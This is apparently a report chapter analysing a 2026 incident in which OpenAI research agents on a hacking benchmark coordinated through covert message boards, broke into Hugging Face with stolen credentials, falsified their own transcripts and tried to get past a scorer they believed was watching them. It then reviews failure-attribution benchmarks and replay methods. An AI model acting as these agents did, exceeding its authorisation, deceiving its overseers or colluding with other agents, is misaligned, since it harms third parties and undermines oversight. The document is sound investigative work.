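METR had argued for outside investigations of incidents like this one. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wanted investigators to establish which models were involved, under what conditions, and which safeguards were active. The agreement with OpenAI covered less than METR had proposed. It listed seven questions, one added at OpenAI's request. It left out whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour.

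Critics in online discussions said that three people and six days were far too few for an incident of this size. Some said the report should not be called independent, because OpenAI chose the scope and the data, could redact the text and could decline to invite METR again. They also objected that METR could not run the research model responsible for most of the attack, and that it relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part, to analyse the transcripts. One critic thought METR should have publicly withdrawn when it could not see how the agents first began to cooperate.

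METR's report already addresses many of these points. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. It says it depends on good relationships with AI companies, and that it worried a harsh report might discourage them from inviting outsiders in future. It admits this influenced its judgement while drafting the report and negotiating redactions, but stands by its conclusions. It also points out that OpenAI twice invited it back to fill gaps METR had identified, and supplied over a thousand unredacted transcripts. METR says it could not have done the work in the six days allowed without AI help.

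The published report gives some reason to trust METR on the week it examined. METR disclosed that OpenAI's first selection of transcripts had covered only about 30% of the activity, and it reported falsified entries that fit badly with OpenAI's account. A company with full control over the text would probably have removed both. OpenAI's influence over what METR examined did more damage. The public still depends almost entirely on OpenAI's version of the warnings in May and June and of the takeover of OpenAI's own systems on 19 July.

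One critic wanted a neutral investigator with the access and editorial independence of the NTSB. In the Tempe case, the NTSB also relied on Uber for much of its data, but it did not need Uber's permission to investigate or publish. Quinn Emanuel, working for Cruise and GM, was less independent than METR, yet it interviewed far more people and could read employees' messages. METR spoke in depth with nine researchers and was not given the messages OpenAI's responders sent one another on 27 June and 5 July.

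## The Hugging Face intrusion, 2026: establishing why the agents did it

The investigators broadly agree on what the agents did but disagree about why. Hugging Face and OpenAI describe an attempt to steal the answers to a test. METR concludes that the agents mainly wanted to understand the program that scored their tasks.

### Answers, or information about the scorer

Hugging Face published a technical timeline after its first disclosure, and Schneier (2026) quotes the summary in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. As far as the company could infer, the attacker thought Hugging Face might host the benchmark's reference solutions and broke in to take them. The company based this on about 17,600 recovered actions. It reconstructed them from the attacker's logs on a code sandbox, according to a passage skybrian quotes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging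 Face*.

Hugging Face had evidence besides the agents' actions. By then it knew that the agents had been taking the ExploitGym test, and anyone who knows that will naturally suspect them of stealing answers. The timeline also describes the attacker as one agent with one point of view, although hundreds of agents took part and could have had different aims.

The agents' actions are consistent with trying to steal answers, but also with other motives. OpenAI reports that agents downloaded a 731 MB private file belonging to CyberGym, a similar benchmark that shares many tasks with ExploitGym. Such a file might contain solutions, recordings of other agents' attempts or details of the scoring. The download would look the same in a log whichever of these the agents wanted.

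METR could look for motives in the attacking agents' reasoning text. It had AI agents read the transcripts of 100 attackers that joined in the busiest hour, from about 08:00 to 09:00 UTC on 11 July, and tag every motive the attackers expressed.

| Motive expressed | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, its source code or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other agents' runs | 89 |
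| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 of the 100 agents must have expressed both of the top two motives, so Hugging Face named a motive that most of them had. METR's conclusion depends on which of the two mattered more. The AI analyst judged that about 60% of the agents were mainly interested in the scorer and roughly 30% in solutions or other agents' runs.

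METR did not have time to check these classifications carefully and warns that they may contain errors. If 16 of the agents in the first group belonged in the second, the order would be reversed. The motives also overlap, because an agent might want another agent's run in order to learn about the scorer. METR suspects that this was true of many agents in the 30% group, which would strengthen its conclusion. The sample covers only one hour, and agents that began the attack or switched to it around noon may have had other priorities.

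A better argument for METR's view is that the agents already had the answers. To pass an ExploitGym task, an agent has to submit a "flag", a piece of data that proves it broke into the target software. Within hours of starting the message board, agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. One of them then extracted a real flag from its target and confirmed that it matched the calculated one. A worked solution could still have helped an agent find a permitted way to get its flag, but many agents were already confident that no permitted way existed for their tasks.

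OpenAI also had the reasoning text but still writes that the agents were looking for solutions, so differences in access to records don't fully explain the disagreement. METR's ranking has more support because OpenAI does not publish a count of motives. OpenAI and Hugging Face describe what the agents inferred in very similar words, which suggests that one account may have drawn on the other.

Some agents had different reasons. PHASEONE[big], which coordinated much of the agents' work, hoped that Hugging Face's servers might supply the software the agents had to attack, which would let them swap in an easier version. It seemed to lose interest when other agents found no connection. This would fit that motive, but its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may have run out of budget instead. JAN183411, which METR identifies as the first to run commands on a Hugging Face server, wrote vaguely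 that old logs might contain something new and that it could help others. METR thinks agents joined partly because of a general inclination to help other agents, but only 21 of the 100 agents expressed this as a motive.

The reasoning text also shows that agents knew they were exceeding their instructions. One wrote that the user had authorised only the target server. Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but continued because "task impossible, peers doing it". Investigators cannot tell from an action log whether an agent misunderstood its limits or ignored them. METR found no agent that considered the attack part of its task, although it checked only 10 to 30 transcripts for this.

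### The check that did not exist

If the agents could calculate their flags, they could simply have submitted them. They held back because they expected to fail. Their instructions said they would fail if they used anything other than a specified software flaw. From reading the ExploitGym paper, they also believed that a scorer would go through their transcripts to see how they had obtained the flag. (Here "believed" means only that they wrote and acted as if it were true.)

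The agents attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how to get past this check but, as METR understands it, OpenAI never set it up. The agents could have gotten perfect scores by submitting the flags they had calculated.

This false belief explains behaviour that otherwise makes little sense. Agents described themselves as "poisoned" once they had seen a calculated flag, because they thought the scorer would find it in their transcripts and disqualify them. They warned newcomers not to look at their flags, and they worked hard to falsify their own transcripts.

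An investigator with only an action log would see that the agents had the right answer, did not submit it, and broke into another company instead. The investigator might conclude that the agents had never been trying to pass the test, and look for a more sinister aim.

To identify a false belief, an investigator needs evidence of both what the agents expected and what was true. The transcripts and board messages provide evidence of the agents' expectations, which can be checked against OpenAI's settings for the test. METR had no direct access to OpenAI's systems, so it presumably relied on the company for those settings. The Cruise taxi's log presented a similar problem because it accurately recorded a wrong classification.

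The agents' actions support their reasoning text, which on its own can leave out real influences, as the hint experiments showed. Some agents apparently crashed their own runs while testing ways to falsify transcripts, a risk they would have had little reason to take if they thought nobody would read the transcripts. The agents also made no apparent effort to disguise their reasoning text, although a scorer that read the full transcripts could have read that too, and METR is not sure why. The lack of disguise makes the text somewhat more credible, since an agent that does not expect its reasoning to be read has less reason to make it misleading.

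Some agents may have held the belief less firmly than others. Shortly before submitting its task, agent 49903 considered a riskier trick, but dropped it after deciding that the evidence for the calculated flag was good enough. METR did not carefully investigate what agents eventually submitted, and many of them stopped running on 12 July, probably before they could submit anything. OpenAI's scoring records could help. If they show that agents passed impossible tasks by submitting calculated flags, that would confirm that nothing was checking the agents' methods.

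The attack plausibly would not have happened if the agents had known how OpenAI scored them. Running the same tasks again and truthfully telling the agents that only the flag counts would test this, but neither METR nor OpenAI reports having done so. OpenAI told METR that even its own researchers could no longer use the research model behind most of the attack.

### The agent that started the message board

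The agent that started the main message board called itself PHASEONE10841. It had concluded that its task was impossible, noticed that other agents were using the same server, and created a directory whose name was a request for help. Other agents found the directory and copied the method. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

PHASEONE10841 apparently did not realise that it had inspired other agents to start messaging. In METR's paraphrase of its reasoning, it was excited that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time. If an investigator had asked it who started the board, it might have sincerely given the wrong answer.

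The agent could see the replies but not what the other agents had read before writing them. METR had those agents' transcripts, which show them finding the existing messages and then posting their own. The agent was therefore a good source for what had appeared on the board, but not for why. It could see the timing, though, and a more careful reader might have wondered why the other agents all made the discovery just after its own first message.

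PHASEONE10841's account was partly true. Other agents had independently set up a different message board about five hours earlier, which PHASEONE10841 did not know about. So more than one agent had discovered messaging, but most of the agents PHASEONE10841 was hearing from had not.

METR used the same method to trace how agents came to use personal mailboxes. One agent created a mailbox on the evening of 9 July, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent wrote in its reasoning that mailboxes were not the existing convention and that it might introduce them. METR believes this was a second, independent invention. Later, an agent inspected someone else's mailbox and copied the idea. A list of mailboxes in order of creation would suggest that the first agent had inspired all the others.

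The agents also made confident mistakes about their environment. After several containers reset, one agent said the pattern proved the resets were periodic and predicted the time of the next one, but no reset happened then. An investigator who treated the board's messages as findings would have copied such errors into the report.

### GPT-5.6 Sol as an analyst

METR's staff could not have read all the evidence themselves. Many of the roughly 1,300 transcripts were millions of tokens long. If the average was three million (an invented figure, because OpenAI redacted such details), someone who read 300 tokens a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need more than a century to read them all. GPT-5.6 Sol could read them in about ten minutes at 400 million tokens a minute, the processing rate that OpenAI allowed METR by its last visit.

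METR delegated most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed other agents. These analyst agents searched the full set of transcripts for 12 kinds of behaviour and wrote well over a thousand pages. METR's staff read many board messages and parts of many transcripts, but the analyst agents had usually picked out those parts.

The analysts made serious mistakes. One missed a large amount of data when it prepared an early chart, and METR did not notice for some time. Another reported made-up differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for agents that had considered alerting a human returned ten results, but only three to six were correct. The search for falsified commands missed several cases, including some by PHASEONE10841. The analysts also did so poorly at separating messages about falsifying transcripts from messages about tricking the scorer that METR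 merged the two categories.

The made-up differences are the most troubling of these errors because a fluent description of a difference gives no sign that anything is wrong, whereas missing data leaves a gap that someone may notice. Checking was also slow because the messages were cryptic and METR's staff needed a lot of context to understand them.

GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was studying. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, and labelled the change as temporary diagnostics. The analyst's summary did not make clear that the label was deceptive. When METR asked a second analyst to review the case, it replied that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the change and the agent proposing it might have thought the code's owner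 had too. But those other agents were also taking part in the attack, and the label was false even with their approval.

An analyst that readily accepts an agent's viewpoint will probably also accept its stated motives. The 60% figure is therefore best read as the share of agents whose reasoning text, to a sympathetic reader, presented the scorer as their main interest. METR warns that its examples may also make the agents look less deceptive, more impressive and better coordinated than they were.

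METR did not notice any lies by the analysts but was not confident that it would have. A summary that plays down an agent's deception looks the same whether the analyst is careless, sympathetic or dishonest. During the attack, GPT-5.6 Sol had cooperated with other agents in activity it knew to be unwanted, and METR worried that reading about this might make the analysts more likely to collude with the agents they were studying.

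METR could have tested for some of these problems without knowing the model's intentions. It could have added invented examples of deception to some transcripts and counted how many the analysts reported. With OpenAI's permission, it could also have had another company's model classify the motives again. If that model had put far fewer agents in the scorer group, the 60% figure would have looked like a product of GPT-5.6 Sol's biases. Hugging Face's AI analysts ran on GLM-5.2, so their mistakes are less likely to match those of METR's analysts.

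### What made the agents behave this way

An agent's motive for attacking Hugging Face does not explain why the models were willing to behave this way. OpenAI names several causes, some better supported than others.

| Proposed cause | OpenAI's evidence | Type of evidence | Did METR examine the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible tasks | Agents on the board mostly discussed tasks that no model had solved | Association | Yes, in general terms |
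| Long runs | Use of the board by level of reasoning effort | Association | Only briefly |
| Training | Cheating and related behaviour increased during past training runs | Trend, with individual examples | No |
| Missing production instructions and software | Adding them sharply reduced attacks on infrastructure | Experiment | No |

#### Impossible tasks and long runs

ExploitGym has 898 tasks, of which 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

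This association is stronger evidence of a cause than many are, because the message board cannot have made the tasks impossible and the same models worked on both kinds of task. The reasoning text also shows how an impossible task could have led an agent to use the board, since PHASEONE10841 asked for help because it thought its task could not be solved. METR adds that agents working on software flaws often want to download other versions of the software, which led them to Artifactory. But unsolved tasks may differ in other ways, and agents probably work on them for longer.

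Unsolved tasks may still be possible, and some impossible tasks may have been counted as solved. METR cites an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that roughly 30% to 40% of the targets cannot be exploited through the intended flaw. If this applies to all 898 tasks, at least 269 are impossible, 71 more than the 198 that no model had solved. The estimate may be too high, but if OpenAI checked only the flag, models could also have "solved" impossible tasks without using the intended flaw.

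Impossible tasks were not enough on their own to make agents use the board. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. If it launched 20,000 and spread them evenly across the tasks, about 4,400 would have had an unsolved one. Only about 1,200 agents used the board, so most of those with unsolved tasks would not have used it.

OpenAI's earlier records support the link with impossible tasks. On 8 May, an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet using files it could not access, and it tried to reach the internet through Artifactory. On 12 May, another agent left a note in Artifactory asking for a missing protein database file. On 13 May, an agent that needed the same file used a leaked access token to search Hugging Face for it. None of these agents was taking a hacking test. These cases make it harder to accept OpenAI's description of the July incident as a "rare and unexpected confluence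 of events".

OpenAI also reports that agents became more likely to use the board the longer it let them work. Long reasoning may make agents more willing to break rules, or longer runs may simply give them more time to find the board. If every agent had a 1% chance of finding the board in each hour, about 10% would find it within 10 hours and 39% within 50 hours. OpenAI could help separate these explanations by publishing the rate per hour, or the share of agents that used the board among those that found it.

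#### Training

After the incident, OpenAI searched the reasoning text from past training runs and found that cheating had increased during the runs that contributed to the incident. Attempts to probe infrastructure also increased over part of one run. Unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant overall, but serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply.

Two examples show how training could have encouraged this. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way into the environment where the original was stored, copied it and was rewarded. Another had to give a social media post a particular timestamp, but the website had no way to set one. The agent gave itself full control of the computer, changed the time and was also rewarded.

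These examples are good evidence that training sometimes rewarded agents for breaking out of their limits. The trends are weaker evidence that those rewards caused the July attack. The models were presumably becoming more capable during training, so they may have found more ways to cheat even if the rewards had not made them more inclined to. OpenAI's reviewers also knew what had happened at Hugging Face and had improved their search for that kind of behaviour. This probably helped them find real cases, but it may also have led them to interpret ambiguous ones as warnings.

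OpenAI thinks the agents learned to communicate in unauthorised ways partly because it had trained them to work together using an official tool. PHASEONE10841's reasoning seems to be evidence against this, because it describes messaging through directory names as a new idea. But the reasoning text can't settle the question, because training can make an idea more likely to occur to a model without leaving it any memory of where the idea came from. A better test would be to train a copy of the model without the tasks that had rewarded this behaviour, then run it on ExploitGym.

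#### The changed instructions and software

OpenAI's strongest type of evidence comes from an experiment it ran after the incident. It built a test to measure how often a model attacks infrastructure outside its task during ExploitGym, then added the system prompt (standing instructions to the model) and the harness (the software that connects the model to its tools) that it uses in production. OpenAI writes that with both added, the rate of attacks "can drop over 100x".

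A change this large would be unlikely to be chance if OpenAI ran enough trials, but OpenAI does not say how many it ran. It also does not say which model it tested. It stopped running the research model on 25 July, so any test after that date must have used a different one. It describes the harness as ChatGPT's in one place and as that of Codex, its coding agent, in another. It calls the results preliminary, and its use of "can" suggests that the effect was not always this large.

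OpenAI changed the instructions and the software together, so the result does not show which made the difference. OpenAI would need to test each change alone to find out. The experiment supports the claim that the production setup would have made an attack like this much less likely. It does not show that the behaviour came from the lack of that setup, because instructions can restrain a tendency that a model learned in training.

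#### What METR could not examine

OpenAI had added to METR's list the question of whether the nature of ExploitGym had contributed. METR could therefore examine whether the benchmark was partly to blame, but not whether OpenAI's own training was. OpenAI's planned fixes were also outside METR's scope. OpenAI did publish evidence against itself, including the two cases in which it had rewarded agents for breaking out, but METR did not check it.

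## Experiments on finding the faulty step in an agent's log

METR could check only a small part of what its AI analysts wrote about the Hugging Face transcripts. To measure how often such analysis is right, researchers need failed runs in which someone has already identified the error. In a task they call failure attribution, an analyst, usually a language model, receives the log of a failed run and has to name the step where the run went wrong. Researchers have built several benchmarks for this task since 2025.

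### The first benchmarks

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a dataset of 184 logs of failed runs by 127 multi-agent systems. In these systems, several AI agents with different jobs, such as browsing the web or reading files, take turns working on a question. Three human experts labelled each log with the agent responsible and the "decisive error", the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

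The experts spent about 84 hours labeling the logs, or 27 minutes per log. Each first labeled a third of the logs and marked 15% to 30% of their labels as uncertain. The three then discussed the uncertain labels until they all agreed, and checked one another's work. The final labels therefore record a consensus, and the experts might not have chosen the same steps independently.

Zhang and colleagues then had GPT-4o look for the errors in three ways: reading the whole log at once, reading one step at a time and stopping at the first mistake, and repeatedly choosing which half of the remaining log contained the mistake. The short logs in the table have at most 10 steps and come from teams of agents that a program assembled, while the long ones have up to 130 steps and come from a system that people designed. Each figure averages the tests that gave GPT-4o the correct answer to the agents'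 question and the tests that did not.

| Method | Right agent, short logs | Right agent, long logs | Exact step, short logs | Exact step, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 52.7% | 54.3% | 13.0% | 4.4% |
| One step at a time | 30.6% | 33.6% | 20.4% | 7.9% |
| Repeated halving | 37.1% | 44.0% | 20.3% | 6.9% |
| Random guess | 29.1% | 12.0% | 19.1% | 4.2% |

The best method for finding the agent at fault was right 53.5% of the time overall, and the best method for finding the faulty step was right 14.2% of the time, compared with 11.6% for random guessing. The 53.5% may overstate the model's ability, because the web-browsing agent made more decisive errors than any other in the long logs, so a model could do fairly well by usually blaming it. Reasoning models also usually missed the exact step. On the long logs, OpenAI's o1 found at best 13.8% of the exact steps and DeepSeek-R1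 found 6.9%.

When answers within five steps of the labelled step counted as correct, reading the whole log was 43.1% accurate on the long logs. An approximate location could save an engineer a lot of reading, but the 11-step window also makes a lucky guess more likely.

In *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) instead tested whether models could find every error in a log and identify its type. Their four annotators marked 841 errors in 148 logs. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 18.3% on logs of research tasks and 5.0% on logs of programming tasks when it had to get both the location and the type right. It scored 54.6% and 23.8% for location alone. The programming logs were too long for three of the eight models to process.

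Many of the 841 errors in TRAIL had little to do with whether the run failed, so a model that found them all would still have to work out which ones affected the outcome. About 42% were badly formatted output or a failure to follow an instruction, and annotators rated many of these as low impact.

### How far people agree on the error

A benchmark score means little if people can't agree on the right answers. Deshpande and colleagues had reviewers check 63 of the logs, and the reviewers changed the labels on only about 5% of the recorded operations. The researchers take this as a sign of high agreement, but the reviewers were correcting existing labels rather than labeling the logs from scratch, and only 29% of the operations in the full dataset contained an error to disagree about. If the reviewed logs had a similar share of errors and all the changes concerned operations with errors, reviewers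 changed the labels on almost a fifth of those operations.

Independent labelling is a better test. For *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three annotators labelled each of 486 failed runs. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement on the critical step was 0.91 for tasks that averaged 29 steps and 0.67 for programming tasks that averaged 120. They produced no usable majority label in about 8% of the programming runs. In a separate project, three annotators sorted multi-agent failures by type instead of looking for a step. Their agreement was 0.88, but they compared only 15 runs.

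Long logs are probably harder because there is more to read and because a mistake can affect many later steps. Failures also tend to leave no error message for an investigator to search for. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, classed about 75% of the failures it recorded as silent, meaning that the run finished without an error message and produced a plausible but unusable answer.

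*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) handles the disagreement by combining several annotators' judgements, so a log can have more than one failure-inducing step. This seems to describe long runs more faithfully, though it makes a simple accuracy score harder to define.

### The scores of 2026

Some newer scores are much higher than those from 2025. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that found the exact faulty step in 90.9% of 6,257 logs from Who&When Pro, a larger successor to Who&When. On TraceElephant, a set of 218 failures that agents produced without any interference, the same method found the step in 27.1%.

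The difference probably comes largely from how researchers made the failures. *ReCast* (2026) explains that researchers built Who&When Pro by taking successful runs, injecting an error into each, and keeping the runs that then failed. They know where they put each error, so they don't need annotators to agree on its location. But an injected error may stand out from the text around it in a way that an agent's own mistakes do not.

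The design of RecordRoute strengthens this suspicion. It is a program, not a language model, that learns from labelled examples which words and word fragments tend to mark the faulty step. Such a program would be unlikely to reach 90.9% unless the injected errors had recognisable wording. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found surface cues of this kind in Who&When Pro. In another benchmark, which mixes injected and natural failures, a classifier that read one turn at a time did better than GPT-4.1 on the injected errors and worse on the natural ones. The two tied overall, but that result depended on the proportion of injected to natural errors.

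The TraceElephant logs are also longer, with about 27 steps each, compared with about six in the Who&When Pro logs that Duan and colleagues used. A random guess would be right roughly one time in 27 on TraceElephant and one time in six on Who&When Pro. The 27.1% is therefore well above chance, and it is higher than the 18.8% and 11.0% scored by two other trained programs. The only language models in the comparison were three fairly small, older ones with no special training, so the comparison is weak evidence of how the strongest current models would do on natural failures.

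Who&When is still hard for newer models. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) tested how well several open and commercial models could find the errors in its logs. All of them had poor step accuracy, and larger models were not consistently better. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) reran ten earlier methods with two recent models, both on Who&When and on LongRCA, which has 1,140 logs averaging 156 steps. It also introduced a method that traces backwards from the final answer and shows the model mainly the steps that contributed to it. This method was only 1.8 to 3.3 percentage points more accurate than the best rival, but it used 66% to 90% fewer tokens.

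Duan and colleagues found that RecordRoute classified errors more accurately from the step it had picked than from the whole log. It got the agent, step and type all correct in 77.5% of the Who&When Pro logs when it classified the error from that step alone, and in 69.3% when it used the whole log. Later steps repeat the error or react to it, which can hide what kind of error it was. More evidence does seem to help with finding the step. According to *ReplayRCA* (2026), the TraceElephant researchers showed that full traces and an environment that can be run again both improve attribution.

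A method that is right about a quarter of the time can help an investigator decide where to look first in one real failure, but it can't support a finding. Such methods may be more useful for analyzing many failures together. Zhang and colleagues found that all three of their methods correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures across the long logs, even though they were often wrong about individual runs.

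### What makes an error decisive

Zhang and colleagues define a decisive error using the counterfactual test and a rule for breaking ties. They write Z = 1 for a failed run and Z = 0 for a successful one. They take a failed run, replace the mistaken action at step t with a correct one, and keep everything before it unchanged. The mistake is decisive if Z changes from 1 to 0. If several mistakes meet this condition, they choose the earliest.

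Suppose the architecture firm's agent made two mistakes before it deleted the contracts. At step 4 it accepted a list of cut-off file names without asking for the full ones. At step 9 it went ahead with the deletion without opening any of the files. Either asking for the full names or opening the files would have saved the contracts, so both mistakes pass the test, and the tie-break selects step 4.

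A benchmark needs a rule like this because it has to mark one answer as correct. But step 4 is not more important just because it came earlier. A model that picked step 9 would score zero, although the firm might find it easier to require a check before every deletion than to anticipate every faulty list. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) observes that the decisive errors in Who&When tend to come early in the log, which may be partly because the rule favours early steps.

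The definition has the same problem with backup causes as the counterfactual test in general. If the agent deleted the contracts at step 9 and ran a clean-up command at step 14 that would have deleted them anyway, neither mistake counts as decisive.

Whether this counterexample works depends on what happens after the correction. Zhang and colleagues say that later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". If that includes removing the clean-up command, correcting step 9 saves the contracts, so step 9 is decisive. If the agent instead continues on its own after the correction, step 9 is not decisive. Two careful annotators could read the definition differently and so label the same log differently.

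*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) handles steps that interact by estimating Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit. The method averages how much each correction adds across every possible order of making them. In the first contracts example, whichever correction comes first saves the contracts and the other adds nothing, so each gets half the credit. In the second example, whichever comes second saves them and the other adds nothing, so each again gets half. This split is fair in both cases, but the firm needs only one of the corrections in the first example and both in the second. An investigator who uses Shapley values should therefore also report what happened with each correction alone and with both.

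*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) instead defines the origin of a failure as the earliest step where the state of the run departed from what it should have been in a way that led to the failure. For the contracts, this could be the step where the tool returned the cut-off names, before the agent had done anything wrong. Zhang and colleagues' definition covers only agents' actions, so it excludes the supplier's 30-character limit, and even a perfect score on Who&When would not show where the fault came from.

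### How counterfactual replay works

The experts who labelled Who&When had to judge from the log what would have happened after a correction. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues for running the corrected version instead. *VERSE* (2026), which reran recorded programming tasks, found that reading a log identified the kind of failure far more reliably than the faulty step. It similarly concludes that finding the step requires running the agent again.

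A replay has five stages:

1. The investigator restores the files, tools and conversation to their state just before the suspected step. VERSE starts each replay from a fresh copy of the original task.
2. The investigator keeps all the earlier steps as they were. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) warns that if the agent repeats the whole task, the new run may diverge for reasons unrelated to the change.
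3. The investigator changes one thing and lets the same agent continue without help.
4. The investigator repeats this many times, and also runs the agent from the same point with nothing changed.
5. The investigator compares how often the two sets of runs succeed.

Here is an example with invented numbers. The supplier restores Friday's session on an isolated copy of the shared drive, just before step 4. In 20 runs it leaves the agent's original action in place, and the contracts survive in 2 of them. In another 20 it replaces that action with a request for the full names, and the contracts survive in 14, raising the success rate from 10% to 70%.

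If the change made no difference, a gap this large in its favour would occur by chance about once in 8,000 such experiments. The size of the effect is less certain, because with 20 runs on each side the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 to 77 percentage points.

The investigator can also estimate whether the correction would have prevented the failure on Friday. The estimate treats the two rates as exact and imagines each unchanged run paired with a corrected one. The unchanged agent failed in 18 of 20 runs and succeeded in two, so at most two of the 14 corrected successes would have happened anyway. The correction would then have prevented between 12 and 14 of the 18 failures, which puts the chance that it would have saved the contracts on Friday between 67% and 78%.

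The result does not show that step 4 is the only cause. The contracts were still lost in six of the corrected runs, so something else can also go wrong, and a correction at step 9 might prevent the loss just as well. The result also does not show why the agent accepted the list, or whether training made it reluctant to ask questions.

It may not even show that step 4 was a mistake, because a replacement can help by adding information the agent never had. If the supplier inserted a note at step 8 saying that some of the files were signed contracts, the agent would probably spare them, even if it had done nothing wrong at step 8. ReplayRCA gives credit for a change that repairs the run, and says that an effective change need not be made at the earliest cause of the failure.

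An investigator who skips the unchanged runs, knowing that the original failed, could miss that the agent in this example succeeds 10% of the time with no correction. One successful replay could therefore easily be luck. VERSE counts a repair only if a second replay also succeeds, which would reduce the chance of a false success here from 10% to 1%. An investigator who tries 40 steps should be stricter still, because at 1% each, there is about a one in three chance that at least one useless repair would pass.

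Causal Agent Replay instead has the same model choose its action at that step again and measures how the outcomes change. This tests whether the agent's original action was an unlucky choice. If the agent nearly always accepts cut-off names, choosing again will rarely change anything, so the method will give step 4 little weight even though deliberately correcting it would save the contracts.

Replay also requires a system that can return to an earlier point. *DoVer* (2025), which tests suspected errors by intervening and running the agents again, reports that adding this ability to two existing systems took considerable engineering work. A company that wants to replay failures has to prepare for it beforehand.

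### Why a replay may not match the original

The most familiar reason that repeated runs differ is random sampling. Most products choose each token partly at random, and a different choice early in a run can send the agent to a different file or website, which may change everything after it. Engineers can turn off random sampling by setting the "temperature" to zero, which makes the model always take the most probable token.

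A model's answers to the same prompt can vary even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a technical article from an AI company, describes an experiment in which an open model, Qwen3-235B, answered the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City".

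The cause is how computers round numbers. They keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. If a program adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because rounding removes the 0.1. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which it adds numbers for each request. The differences are usually tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, they can change which one ranks higher, so other users' requests can change an agent's answer.

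Thinking Machines rewrote the calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 answers were identical. This made the system slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds with an improved version. The fix also depends on using the same hardware and software, since a different chip may still give a different result.

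An agent's run can be much longer than these 1,000-token answers, so it has more chances to diverge. But different text does not always lead to a different action. Queens is part of New York City, so an agent that wrote either phrase might act in much the same way afterward. An investigator usually learns more from how often the agent deletes the contracts than from whether it repeats its original words.

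Exact repetition is still a useful check on the setup. If an unchanged replay reproduces the original log token for token, the investigator can be confident that the restored session matches the real one. The investigator still needs many runs with small variations, because 20 identical replays at temperature zero contain no more information than one, and a slightly different file list might have led to another result.

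Other differences come from outside the model. A website may have changed, a database may have new entries, or the supplier may already have repaired the tool that cut off the names. Investigators can use saved tool outputs in place of live ones, but only while the agent makes the same requests it made on Friday. If a corrected agent requests something new, there is no saved output to return. In the Hugging Face case, investigators would also have needed a realistic copy of the company's servers, since they could hardly repeat the attack on the real ones.

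Finally, the model may no longer be available. Companies retire old models and update current ones, and OpenAI has stopped running the research model from the Hugging Face attack. An investigator can rerun the session with a successor, but that tests what the successor would do. Uber's replay of the Tempe crash had the same limitation, because it used software from six months after the crash.

When the model and its environment have been preserved, an investigator can replay the agent's run from step 4, where it has no record of the deletion or of anyone's questions about it. The investigator can let it continue 20 times, then change one line and let it continue another 20 times, without earlier runs affecting later ones. Human witnesses can't be reset this way. The NTSB could return to the street in Tempe, but it could not restore Vasquez to her state of mind six seconds before the crash,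 without hindsight or the effects of earlier interviews.

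## Laws and databases that decide which records exist

Investigators can replay a failed run only if the company chose beforehand to keep the necessary records. Some laws now limit that choice, but only for certain systems. Several of these laws require companies to report a failure but not to keep the logs needed to check the report.

### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or AI that acts as a safety component in a medical device, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These records are meant to help people identify risks and monitor how the system is working. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, the log must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input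 produced a match, and who checked the result. For other high-risk systems, the Act largely leaves the choice of events to the company that builds them.

That company, which the Act calls the provider, must keep the logs under its control for at least six months. So must the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change the period. Six months is long enough to investigate a failure that someone notices at once, but too short for one that emerges slowly. If a recruitment system starts rejecting qualified older applicants in January and nobody sees the pattern until September, the employer could lawfully have deleted January's logs in July.

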